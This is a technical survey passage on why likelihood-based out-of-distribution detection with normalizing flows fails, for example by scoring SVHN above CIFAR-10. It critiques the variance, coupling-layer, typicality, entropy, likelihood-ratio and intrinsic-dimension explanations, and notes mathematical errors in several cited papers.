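where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_\theta$ at $x_0$ and the $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices of the two data sets. If the log density curves downward in every direction, data that stay closer to the mean in every direction score higher.

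For CV-Glow they reduced $H$ to one squared coefficient $\alpha_c^2$ per colour channel. They then inserted the measured pixel variances, summed over the 1,024 positions in the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 has sums of 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in the three channels, and SVHN has 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. With a base variance of $\sigma^2$, the predicted advantage of SVHN is

$$\frac1{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)\ge 0 .$$

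Because squares cannot be negative, "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" concludes that SVHN would score higher than CIFAR-10 under any constant-volume Glow, whatever its parameters. The paper extends this result to any log-concave base distribution, meaning one whose log density never curves upward, such as a Gaussian or logistic. It describes SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance.

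ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour data sets, and the argument correctly predicts that the ImageNet model gives higher scores to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN than to ImageNet itself. It also explains why detection succeeds when the training and unfamiliar data sets are swapped. In a direct test, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

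However, this greying test cannot show that variance is the cause, because greying also reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which makes an image smoother and easier to predict.

### Why it does not hold for every parameter setting

The derivation in Appendix G of the paper omits a derivative from CV-Glow's additive layers, which compute $a'=a+t(b)$. It correctly sets the derivative of $a'$ with respect to $a$ to one, but leaves out the derivative with respect to $b$, which affects $a'$ through the network $t$. Without that derivative, the flow reduces to a linear map that treats each pixel position separately. With a Gaussian base, such a flow could only produce a Gaussian density with independent pixels, which is a very poor model of photographs.

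The appendix also assumes that both covariance matrices are diagonal, so pixels are uncorrelated. Either simplification alone removes correlations between pixels from the result.

To see the effect, take two neighbouring pixels with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. One additive layer can subtract $0.8x_2$ from $x_1$, and a fixed scale can then divide the result by 0.6. This flow fits a Gaussian with these correlations exactly:

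$$\log p_\theta(x)=\text{const}-\tfrac12\left[\frac{(x_1-0.8x_2)^2}{0.36}+x_2^2\right].$$

Suppose two OOD sources have the same mean and a variance of only 0.8 in each pixel. On average, the one whose pixels have a correlation of 0.95, as in a very smooth image, scores 0.47 nats higher than normal data, while the one with uncorrelated pixels, as in noise, scores 1.22 nats lower. A formula that ignores $t$, as the appendix does, predicts that both score 0.38 nats higher. Whether OOD data scores higher therefore depends on the correlations as well as the variances, even though this flow has a constant determinant and a Gaussian base.

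The coefficients also contain a smaller error. The appendix multiplies the row sums of the convolution matrices, but the derivative of a chain of such maps comes from the product of the matrices themselves. This error does not change the sign, because the correct coefficients are also sums of squares.

A nonlinear $t$ causes a further problem. With a standard Gaussian base, the full matrix of second derivatives is

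$$H=-J_f^{\top}J_f-\sum_d f_d(x_0)\,\nabla^2 f_d(x_0),$$

where $f_d$ is the $d$-th latent coordinate. The first term always curves downward, but the second can curve either way unless $x_0$ maps to the latent origin. A log-concave base therefore does not guarantee a log-concave density over images.

Even with the correct $H$, the second-order expansion can predict the wrong sign, because $H$ describes the density only near $x_0$. For example, the crescent-shaped density that the flow $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1,\,x_2+x_1^2)$ fits exactly has variances of 1 and 3, and its mean is at $(0,-1)$, in the hollow of the crescent. By exact calculation, a Gaussian OOD source with the same mean, independent coordinates and variances of 0.1 and 1.5 scores 0.2 nats lower than normal data. The correct expansion predicts a score 0.3 nats higher than normal data, and the formula that ignores $t$ predicts one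 1.2 nats higher.

Nalisnick and colleagues describe the expansion as crude. They defend the assumption of equal means by noting that each pixel's mean differs between the data sets by less than 38 of the 256 levels. But a difference of 38 is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its square is 0.022, while the average variance per pixel value differs by only 0.011. Differences in the mean could therefore matter as much as differences in variance at some positions.

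The scores in the first table provide a rough check of the variance explanation. If the log density were quadratic with one curvature per colour channel, the average loss relative to the mean image would be proportional to the variance. The loss rises by 2.88 bits per dimension from the constant grey image, which is close to the mean, to CIFAR-10. SVHN has at least 79% of CIFAR-10's variance in every channel, so its loss should be at least about 2.85. Its actual loss is 2.39, so the variances explain at most a little more than half of the gap between the two datasets. The paper reports a score for a constant image only for the ordinary Glow, so this check applies to the general explanation and not to the formula for CV-Glow.

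Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, provide stronger evidence. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, and raised its standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.02. The AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 levels, which a person would hardly see. Noise of this size adds 0.0001 to the variance of each pixel value, about a hundredth of what SVHN would need to match CIFAR-10. Overall variance therefore cannot explain the reversal, but the noise does make each pixel much harder to predict from its neighbours.

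### Coupling layers that predict the next pixel

Kirichenko and colleagues examined how coupling layers use this predictability. In an affine layer, a large scale $e^{s(b)}$ raises the log determinant but also increases the latent code's norm, which lowers the base term. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only if $a+t(b)$ is already small, so $-t(b)$ must predict $a$ well. An image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict the pixels it changes from those it leaves unchanged.

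Many of RealNVP's layers split the image like a checkerboard, so each pixel that a layer changes has neighbours that the layer leaves alone. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which makes the changed pixels easy to predict from the unchanged ones. In a small RealNVP trained on clothing, the networks predicted these pixels almost as easily for handwritten digits as for clothes. The scale factors the layers applied were largest in plain backgrounds and other patches of a single colour. SVHN images have more such patches than CIFAR-10 images do.

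The same reasoning applies to additive layers, though Kirichenko and colleagues studied affine ones. An additive layer passes the prediction error to the next layer without rescaling it. Training sets the fixed scale to suit the errors on normal images, so an image with smaller errors gets a latent code with a smaller norm and a higher score. In the two-pixel example, the error $x_1-0.8x_2$ has variance 0.36 for normal data but only 0.096 for the smooth OOD source. This explains how CV-Glow can give SVHN higher scores even though the determinant is the same for every image.

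The latent codes also show how little of the images' content the flows had captured. Kirichenko and colleagues arranged the codes as images and could recognise the edges of the originals, especially after averaging over 40 samples of the small random noise that the model adds to pixel values. They also encoded several images with a RealNVP trained on CelebA and resampled the latent coordinates for a central square of 10 by 10 pixels. The decoded images had parts of a face in the square, while the rest stayed almost unchanged, even when the original was a house number. Most coordinates in a code therefore each describe the appearance of a small part of the image.

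Limiting the use of neighbouring pixels reduced the problem but did not always solve it. With a horizontal mask, each layer changes one half of the image based on the other half, so most of the pixels to be predicted have no visible neighbours. In a three-layer flow trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit badly, as expected. But the second layer reproduced the top half almost perfectly, although training on clothing could not have taught it to complete digits.

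Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by what they call coupling layer co-adaptation. The first layer hides information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer reads it back. To make this harder, they designed a cycle mask that divides the image into quadrants and updates each one from the previous one. Information about a quadrant then has to pass through several layers before the flow can use it to predict that quadrant. They compared the masks in RealNVPs of equal size, each with eight coupling layers:

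| Mask | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | OOD scores higher | OOD scores higher |
| Horizontal | OOD higher on average, by less | OOD higher on average, by less |
| Cycle | Normal data higher on average | OOD still slightly higher |

They also kept the usual masks and narrowed the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, forcing all information through a layer of $l$ numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, $l=50$ and $l=10$ gave the clothes much higher likelihoods than the digits. As $l$ fell, the likelihood of the clothes stayed about the same, but the likelihood of the digits dropped. On CelebA, narrowing to as few as 30 numbers improved the ranking, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than CelebA.

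Restricting the flow more tightly thus improved detection. A narrow network can no longer copy local detail, but the flow's determinant can still vary, unlike in a flow with a constant determinant.

The unmodified RealNVP was flexible enough to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and it did so clearly when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But it gave CelebA, which it had not seen, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the separation did not extend to other OOD data. They conclude that the architecture's inductive biases affect OOD detection more than the training objective does. The same flow did better on learned features and tabular data than on pixels, which is consistent with this explanation.

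### Five flows and image complexity

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, doubt that coupling layers are the root of the problem, since PixelCNN has none and fails too. They compared Glow and CV-Glow with two residual flows, iResNet and ResFlow, and an integer discrete flow, IDF. IDF maps whole-number pixel values to whole-number codes, so it has no volume term.

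They measured an image's complexity as its JPEG2000 compressed size divided by the number of pixel values, and made two series of test images with controlled complexity. For the first, they averaged uniform random noise over blocks of increasing size, until the whole image was a single colour. For the second, they took 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images and either blurred them by block averaging or added small patches of weak noise.

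All five flows were trained on CIFAR-10, and in both series they all gave simpler images a higher base density. In Glow and the two residual flows, the log determinant also rose as the images became simpler, so both terms increased the score.

Block averaging reduces the variance of noise along with its complexity, so variance explains the ordering within the noise series as well as complexity does. Comparing the noise with ordinary photographs is more informative. Noise averaged over blocks of two by two pixels has a variance of about 0.021 per pixel value, roughly a third of CIFAR-10's, and nearly the same mean. The second-order formula predicts that CV-Glow scores this noise well above CIFAR-10. But its latent codes were so long that Osada and colleagues left them out of the plot.

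The noise patches give the same result. CV-Glow gave extremely low scores to images with eight noise patches of four by four pixels, although the patches cover at most an eighth of an image and raise its average variance by less than 3%. A constant-volume flow is thus highly sensitive to fine detail, which the formula does not account for.

Osada and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For an image $x$ with complexity $C(x)$ and latent code $z$, they propose

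$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\,\big(1-P\big)\;\le\;C_1\,e^{C(x)},$$

where $P$ is the probability of a small latent ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$, $L$ is the local steepness of the flow and $C_1$ is a constant. When the complexity falls, $P$ or $L$ has to rise. They take a larger $P$ to mean that the code moves towards the dense centre of the latent space, and a larger $L$ to allow a larger determinant.

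The experiments are more convincing than this derivation. In 3,072 dimensions, a small ball has almost no probability under a standard Gaussian, even at the origin. $P$ therefore stays close to zero, and the inequality hardly constrains the position of the code.

They rank the architectures by how strongly the base term responds to complexity, with Glow lowest, the residual flows in the middle, and CV-Glow and IDF highest. In CV-Glow and IDF, the base term accounts for every difference in score between images, while in the other flows the determinant accounts for part of it. An alarm on the full likelihood score uses both terms, so the ranking does not show that a constant volume makes the alarm worse.

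PixelCNN++'s likelihood also depended on image complexity, much as those of CV-Glow and IDF did. However, the AUROCs that Osada and colleagues report for it seem to have been computed with the wrong sign. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, they report 0.83 for SVHN but 0.0003 for noise averaged over two-by-two blocks, which would mean that the noise scored higher than almost every photograph. Reversing the sign changes the SVHN value to 0.17, which agrees with the failures of other models.

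### Newer flows and other likelihood models

The failure still appears in newer work. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.105, with an interval from 0.100 to 0.110, for the raw log-likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. With CelebA as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.496, which is about chance. Both values are close to those for RealNVP and Glow in 2020.

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found that rectified flows, a newer kind of continuous-time flow, also assign higher likelihoods to held-out images that are visually simple. They have this bias even though they have neither coupling layers nor a constant determinant.

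Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, behave similarly. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) scored 12,000 images generated by a model trained on ImageNet. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly simple, with clean backgrounds, and a high likelihood did not reliably indicate good quality.

The models also assign higher density to simpler images within the normal data. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models, and found that the order was largely the same across models. The base models all gave the same training image the lowest density. A detector that flags low-density images would raise most of its false alarms on detailed but ordinary photographs.

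Flows have meanwhile become much better at generating images. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results on ImageNet at up to 256 by 256 pixels. These results are evidence about sample quality, which depends on where the model puts most of its probability, but they do not settle how the model ranks images from other sources.

The failure does not require a constant determinant. Glow and RealNVP, whose volume change can vary, still assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and so do models that are not flows. Replacing a volume-preserving flow with an unrestricted one therefore probably won't remove this error.

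It is unclear whether the restriction makes the error larger or smaller. Nalisnick and colleagues published a histogram for CV-Glow but no AUROC to compare with Glow's. An ideal volume-preserving flow would rank images exactly as the true density does. It would therefore also score SVHN higher if SVHN images have higher density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

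## Competing explanations of the failures and the scores built on them

An ideal volume-preserving flow ranks inputs exactly as the true density does. So when CV-Glow scores SVHN above CIFAR-10, either the true density behind CIFAR-10 is itself higher at SVHN images, in which case a better density model would not help, or the trained flow is far from the ideal one. The same two explanations apply to Glow, whose ideal is the true density itself. Researchers have defended both, and most have also proposed a score based on their explanation.

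### Errors in the model

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, attribute the failures to model families that cannot fit the data. Their example is again a single Gaussian fitted to two tight clusters, here at −1 and +1. They add that OOD data can be closer to the model than the training data are. If each cluster has variance 0.01, the KL divergence from the training data to the model is 1.61 nats, while the divergence from OOD inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.97 nats. Engineers who choose between models by their likelihood on held-out normal data would not notice this problem.

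Song and colleagues base their own score on batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. A trained model normally takes both numbers from its training data, but they compute both from the batch being scored. For a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this change raised the loss on CIFAR-10 only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, but raised the loss on SVHN from 2.44 to 11.10. The SVHN increase is for whole batches of OOD images, so it shows little about how well the score would detect one OOD image among normal ones.

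To explain the effect, Song and colleagues use a small volume-preserving flow, $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=x_2+\gamma\,n(x_1)$, where $n$ is the normalization and $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. They set $\gamma=1$, which they say is the maximum-likelihood value. But the flow's determinant is one for every $\gamma$, so a nonzero $\gamma$ only increases the norm of $z$, which lowers the likelihood. The best value is therefore zero, and at that value the batch statistics have no effect on the score. The example does not explain their measurements, though the measurements are still valid.

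Zhang and colleagues assume that even an infinite sample from the source of CIFAR-10 would not contain a house number. If so, the true density of every SVHN image is zero, a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and every failure results from an error in the model. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

A model can make this error by misplacing very little probability. In their example with a million normal inputs, moving 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD inputs makes each OOD input more likely than each normal one and raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. In general, the share that must move is just over $N_{\text{out}}/(N_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}})$, where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of possible normal and OOD inputs. This share could be tiny when the normal images are textured and the OOD images are smooth, since far more pixel combinations produce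 a textured pattern than a smooth one.

Glow gave SVHN images a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10 images. Suppose that SVHN-like images fill only $2^{-3400}$ of the volume that CIFAR-10-like images fill, as they would if each pixel value had slightly less than half as many plausible levels. A model could then give SVHN-like images $2^{3300}$ times the density of CIFAR-10-like images and still generate one with a probability of only about $2^{-100}$, so in practice it would never produce a house number.

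When Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on clothing with their extra penalty on OOD images, its AUROC against digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. They suspect that architecture and maximum likelihood training together lead to the bad solutions. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure outside images, in a continuous-time flow for speech synthesis, and also attributes it to a bias towards low-level structure.

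### Two objections to the model-error account

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that poor fit cannot be the cause, because a flow also scores its own samples below OOD data, and a flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples. But the same thing happens in Zhang and colleagues' example. After the 1% has moved, 99% of the model's samples are still normal inputs, and each of them has a lower probability than any OOD input. A model that put a little probability in the wrong place would therefore be expected to give its own samples low scores.

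Le Lan and Dinh attack the premise itself. If one adds even slight Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, its density is above zero everywhere, so the two supports overlap. However, a density above zero can still be extremely low. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma=0.01$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and let $v$ be the average variance per pixel value, about 0.06 for CIFAR-10. The average log density of normal images is then at most

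$$D\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right)\approx 3.7\,D$$

nats below the peak of the noise density, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. An image that differs from every noise-free normal image by a root-mean-square distance of $\delta$ per pixel value is at least $D\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats below that peak. Once $\delta$ exceeds 0.027, or seven of the 256 levels, the true density ranks the image below the normal average. Noise alone therefore does not give house numbers a high true density. They would also have to be very close to some possible CIFAR-10 image.

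Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the supports did overlap, no detector could be perfect and a wrong model could beat the right one. They showed the second consequence by treating a large Glow as the true source and training a smaller one on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model was clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the large one, but its AUROC against CelebA was higher, at 0.98 against 0.96. They find these consequences implausible for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The argument about perfect detection is weak, though, because a tiny overlap would cause only a tiny error rate, which no test set could reveal.

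### A limit on how high OOD inputs can score

A constant determinant limits how far an OOD input can score above normal data. Maximum likelihood makes the squared code length average $D$ on the training data, so the highest possible score, at the latent origin, is $D/2$ nats above the normal average, or 0.72 bits per dimension for any $D$. Glow scored SVHN 1.08 bits per dimension above the CIFAR-10 test images, and a constant grey image 2.88 above them. A CV-Glow with a fully trained scale cannot produce gaps this large.

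The limit does not prevent OOD inputs from ranking above normal ones. If nearly all normal codes have squared lengths near 3,072, OOD inputs whose codes are only slightly shorter score higher than nearly all normal inputs, and the AUROC is close to 0.

### Typical sets

Other researchers accept that the true density might be higher at OOD images and conclude that density is the wrong quantity to threshold. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but almost every sample has a squared length within 250 of 3,072. The points with squared length below 1,536 have the highest density, yet the probability of drawing a sample from among them is below $10^{-128}$.

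Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that a model trained on CIFAR-10 places SVHN in a region of this kind. They propose to test whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, where the log density is close to its average. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

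where $\hat H$ estimates the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they draw many batches from held-out normal data and take the 99th percentile of the statistic. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged, with false alarm rates of 1% to 2%.

| Glow trained on | OOD batches from | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
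| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

Averaging over a batch reduces random variation but leaves a systematic shift in the scores unchanged. A monitor that judges inputs one at a time cannot average in this way. When Kim and Yoon applied the same statistic to single images, using ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.887 against SVHN but only 0.363 against CelebA.

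The test used by Nalisnick and colleagues has no power when the two score distributions are the same. A Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 almost the same distribution of scores as CelebA, so the test could not have rejected CIFAR-10 without also rejecting CelebA. With PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches even at $M=25$, though it flagged all of them with Glow.

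The test becomes simpler for a volume-preserving flow. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy from either the model's own samples or the training data, and detection was markedly better with the training data. For a volume-preserving flow with a Gaussian base and a fully trained scale, the two estimates are equal, because the squared code length averages $D$ in both cases. They also compared their test with a similar one that checks whether the latent code is about $\sqrt D$ from the origin. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the second test detected only 9%, 19% and 35% of SVHN batches at the three batch sizes, because it leaves out the determinant. A volume-preserving flow has a constant determinant, so the two tests are almost identical.

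### Problems with the typical set

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that some distributions have log densities that do not concentrate around their average. The two distant clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with variances 0.2 and 0.1, are an example. Their true log densities form two narrow groups about 1,065 nats apart, and the average lies halfway between the groups, where there are almost no normal inputs. OOD points drawn around the centre of the wide cluster with variance 0.13 have log densities close to that average. The typicality test therefore rates them as more typical than nearly all normal data, and its AUROC is practically 0. A plain density threshold has an AUROC of 0.5, because these points score below the tight cluster and above the wide one.

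A density-of-states score handles this case. It fits a second density to the scores of normal data and flags inputs whose score is rare, whether high, low or in between. Zhang and colleagues describe this one-score version as a simplification of the method in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which combines several statistics of a model. For a volume-preserving flow, the score is a function of the latent radius $r$, so the second density is essentially the $\rho(r)$ used to repair the density values after training. The density-of-states method applies a threshold to $\rho(r)$ without dividing it by the sphere's surface area, so it also flags codes too close to the origin.

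Zhang and colleagues consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. For sequences of 100 independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of a one, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 ones. It excludes the all-ones sequence, even though that sequence is $3^{25}$, or roughly 850 billion, times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of the sequences in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher probability. Small size and high probability therefore cannot be reasons to prefer the typical set.

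Despite this objection, flagging unusually high scores makes sense if the expected OOD inputs are smoother than normal data, or if the model is known to overrate such inputs. Zhang and colleagues take the second view, arguing that typicality and density-of-states scores work because they compensate for errors in the model. An operator who uses them gives up some sensitivity to low scores.

Wang and colleagues found that a single multivariate Gaussian fails in the same way as deep models. The density of a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. They take this as evidence that the failures come from high-dimensional probability rather than a defect of deep networks. But a Gaussian is a volume-preserving flow with a linear map and a very poor model of photographs, so its failure is equally consistent with the model-error account.

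The same Gaussian separated the datasets when Wang and colleagues used a different score. A linear transformation turns each normal image into a sequence of uncorrelated values with unit variance. These values are the latent code of the linear flow. Their white-noise test measures the remaining correlation between values at fixed distances in the sequence:

$$Q=D\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between values $l$ places apart, and the sum includes only distances that correspond to vertical neighbours in the image. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.95, though against CelebA it fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

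The white-noise test measures relations between the code's coordinates, unlike the likelihood score of a volume-preserving flow. Wang and colleagues construct a source whose codes repeat the same two numbers, with squares that add up to 2. Every code has a squared length of exactly $D$, so a typicality test accepts all of them, but the white-noise test can detect them from the correlation between values two places apart.

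### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average score of an OOD source $Q$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb E_{Q}[\log p_\theta]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-H(Q).$$

If $Q$ has low entropy, its average score can be higher than that of normal data even though $Q$ diverges more from the model. They argue that SVHN has lower entropy than CIFAR-10 and MNIST lower entropy than Fashion-MNIST, which matches the direction of the failures. Chebyshev's inequality extends the argument from averages to individual inputs. If OOD inputs score $\mu$ higher on average, and the difference between a random OOD score and a random normal score has standard deviation $s$, then the OOD input scores higher with probability at least $1-s^2/\mu^2$. This probability is at least 95% when $\mu = 4.5s$.

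Since the divergence cannot be negative, no model can give a source an average score above $-H(Q)$. This explains why the failures go in one direction, because a source with more entropy than the model's loss on normal data can never have the higher average. It doesn't explain why a model scores a simple source so close to this limit. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so SVHN's entropy is at most about that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reached 2.389 on the same images. If the entropy equals 2.057, the divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model is 0.33 bits per dimension, and it would have to exceed 1.41 for SVHN's average score to fall below CIFAR-10's.

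Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the supports do not overlap, a perfect model has an infinite divergence from $Q$, which outweighs any difference in entropy. They accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, since real models do not behave this way.

Kim and Yoon build on the decomposition. Their experiment with noisy SVHN images, which the flow ranked correctly once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, comes with a theorem. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantage of normal data is at least

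$$\frac D2\log\!\big(e^{2H(Q)/D}+2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)-H(P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $P$ is the normal source. The last two terms together are the model's loss on normal data. With a loss of 3.464 bits per dimension, which Glow had on CIFAR-10 test images, the bound becomes positive at $\sigma=0.0104$ even if the clean OOD images contribute nothing. This is close to the value in the experiment. Any model with such a loss, however wrong it is about clean house numbers, must on average rank the noisy ones lower. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

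The detection method SPEM adds noise to every input before scoring it. A pretrained image classifier measures the input's highest similarity $\lambda$ to any training image, and the noise has standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$. With ResFlow, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.0256 to 0.9915. But the similarity alone reached 0.9954, and a version that gave the flow only the noise reached 0.9942, so on this pair the flow's score reflects little more than the amount of noise.

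The flow can add information when the similarity measure is weak. Kim and Yoon replaced the measure with random numbers that separated normal from OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as normal data, where the plain likelihood already works well, SPEM reached between 0.78 and 0.82. They also report that entropy is not a complete explanation. Models trained on CelebA reacted to pure noise at lower levels than models trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have comparable entropy.

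### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a broader background density $r$. Its average over an OOD source is

$$\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,r)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

so the entropy of $Q$ cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why ratios detect simple images. The cancellation does not guarantee success, because the ratio still depends on how far $Q$ is from the background. It works best when OOD inputs are no further from the background than normal inputs are.

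Ren and colleagues proposed training the background model on randomly altered copies of the normal data, and Schirrmeister and colleagues on millions of unrelated images. Serrà and colleagues subtract the length of the compressed image file, $L(x)$, from the negative log-likelihood. This complexity score is also a likelihood ratio, since a file of $L$ bits corresponds to a background probability of $2^{-L}$.

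Kamkari and colleagues and Kim and Yoon each tested the density, the complexity score and Ren's ratio on several pairs:

| Normal and OOD data | Tested by | Density | Complexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Kim and Yoon | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
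| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Kim and Yoon | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Kamkari and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Kim and Yoon | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

Both alternatives usually help where the density fails, and both do worse than the density where it succeeds. On MNIST, subtracting the file length hurts because clothing needs a longer file than a digit, so the subtraction makes clothing look more normal. The two sets of results also differ widely, especially on the ratio, so the details of the flow and the background matter a great deal. An operator who does not know whether OOD inputs will be simpler or more complex than normal data cannot tell in advance which score to use. If both densities in a ratio come from volume-preserving flows, wrong density values can also reverse the ratio's order.

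### Coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh showed that an invertible change of coordinates can change which of two images has the higher density, even under a perfect model. Everyday conversions can do this. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and converting a pixel value $v$ to light intensity means raising it to roughly the power 2.2. This divides the density by $2.2\,v^{1.2}$ for every pixel value. For images with 3,072 values, the conversion raises the log-density of an image at 0.1 throughout by about 8,560 bits relative to one at 0.5, more than twice the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

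They also give an example in which a perfect density disagrees with human judgment. Nearly all pixels in a simulated picture have one of many near-black shades, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand has a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels. But white covers so few colour values that its density equals that of the near-black shades, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey. (Le Lan and Dinh give the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities are equal only if it is $1/1001$.)

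An invertible map can change the density of individual points even when it leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous map of this kind that swaps the densities of two chosen points. The map first converts the data to a uniform distribution. It then rotates a small region so that the two points trade places, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge, and finally converts back.

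Scores based only on the latent code of a flow with variable volume can be unreliable, because two such flows can both map the data perfectly to a Gaussian and still place the same input at different distances from the origin. In Kim and Yoon's tests with MNIST as normal data, a score based on the code's distance from the origin had an AUROC of 0.006 against Fashion-MNIST, while the full likelihood had 0.979.

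A volume-preserving flow cannot change the density order in this way, so if it fits the data perfectly, the length of the code ranks inputs by their true density. But that density still depends on the input coordinates the engineer chose. Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so the choice matters only for OOD inputs inside the support of the normal data.

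Density ratios do not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the engineer has to choose a background density. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an advantage, because it makes an assumption about OOD inputs explicit. A plain density threshold implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates.

### Intrinsic dimension

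Images fill only a small part of pixel space, and simple images can vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues use this to explain how a model can give OOD data a high density but almost no probability. In their three-dimensional example, the model has a main component with standard deviations $(s,s,\varepsilon)$ and a small one, far away, with $(\varepsilon,s,\varepsilon)$. The main component is nearly a flat sheet, and the small one is nearly a line. If the small component has weight $w$, the ratio of its peak density to that of the main one is

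$$\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $s=1$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $w=0.01$, the line is ten times as dense as the sheet, although only 1% of samples fall near the line. If the OOD data have $k$ fewer dimensions than the in-distribution data, the factor $s/\varepsilon$ becomes $(s/\varepsilon)^k$. With $k=100$ and $s/\varepsilon=10$, the OOD region would be ten billion times as dense as the in-distribution region even if $w$ were $10^{-90}$.

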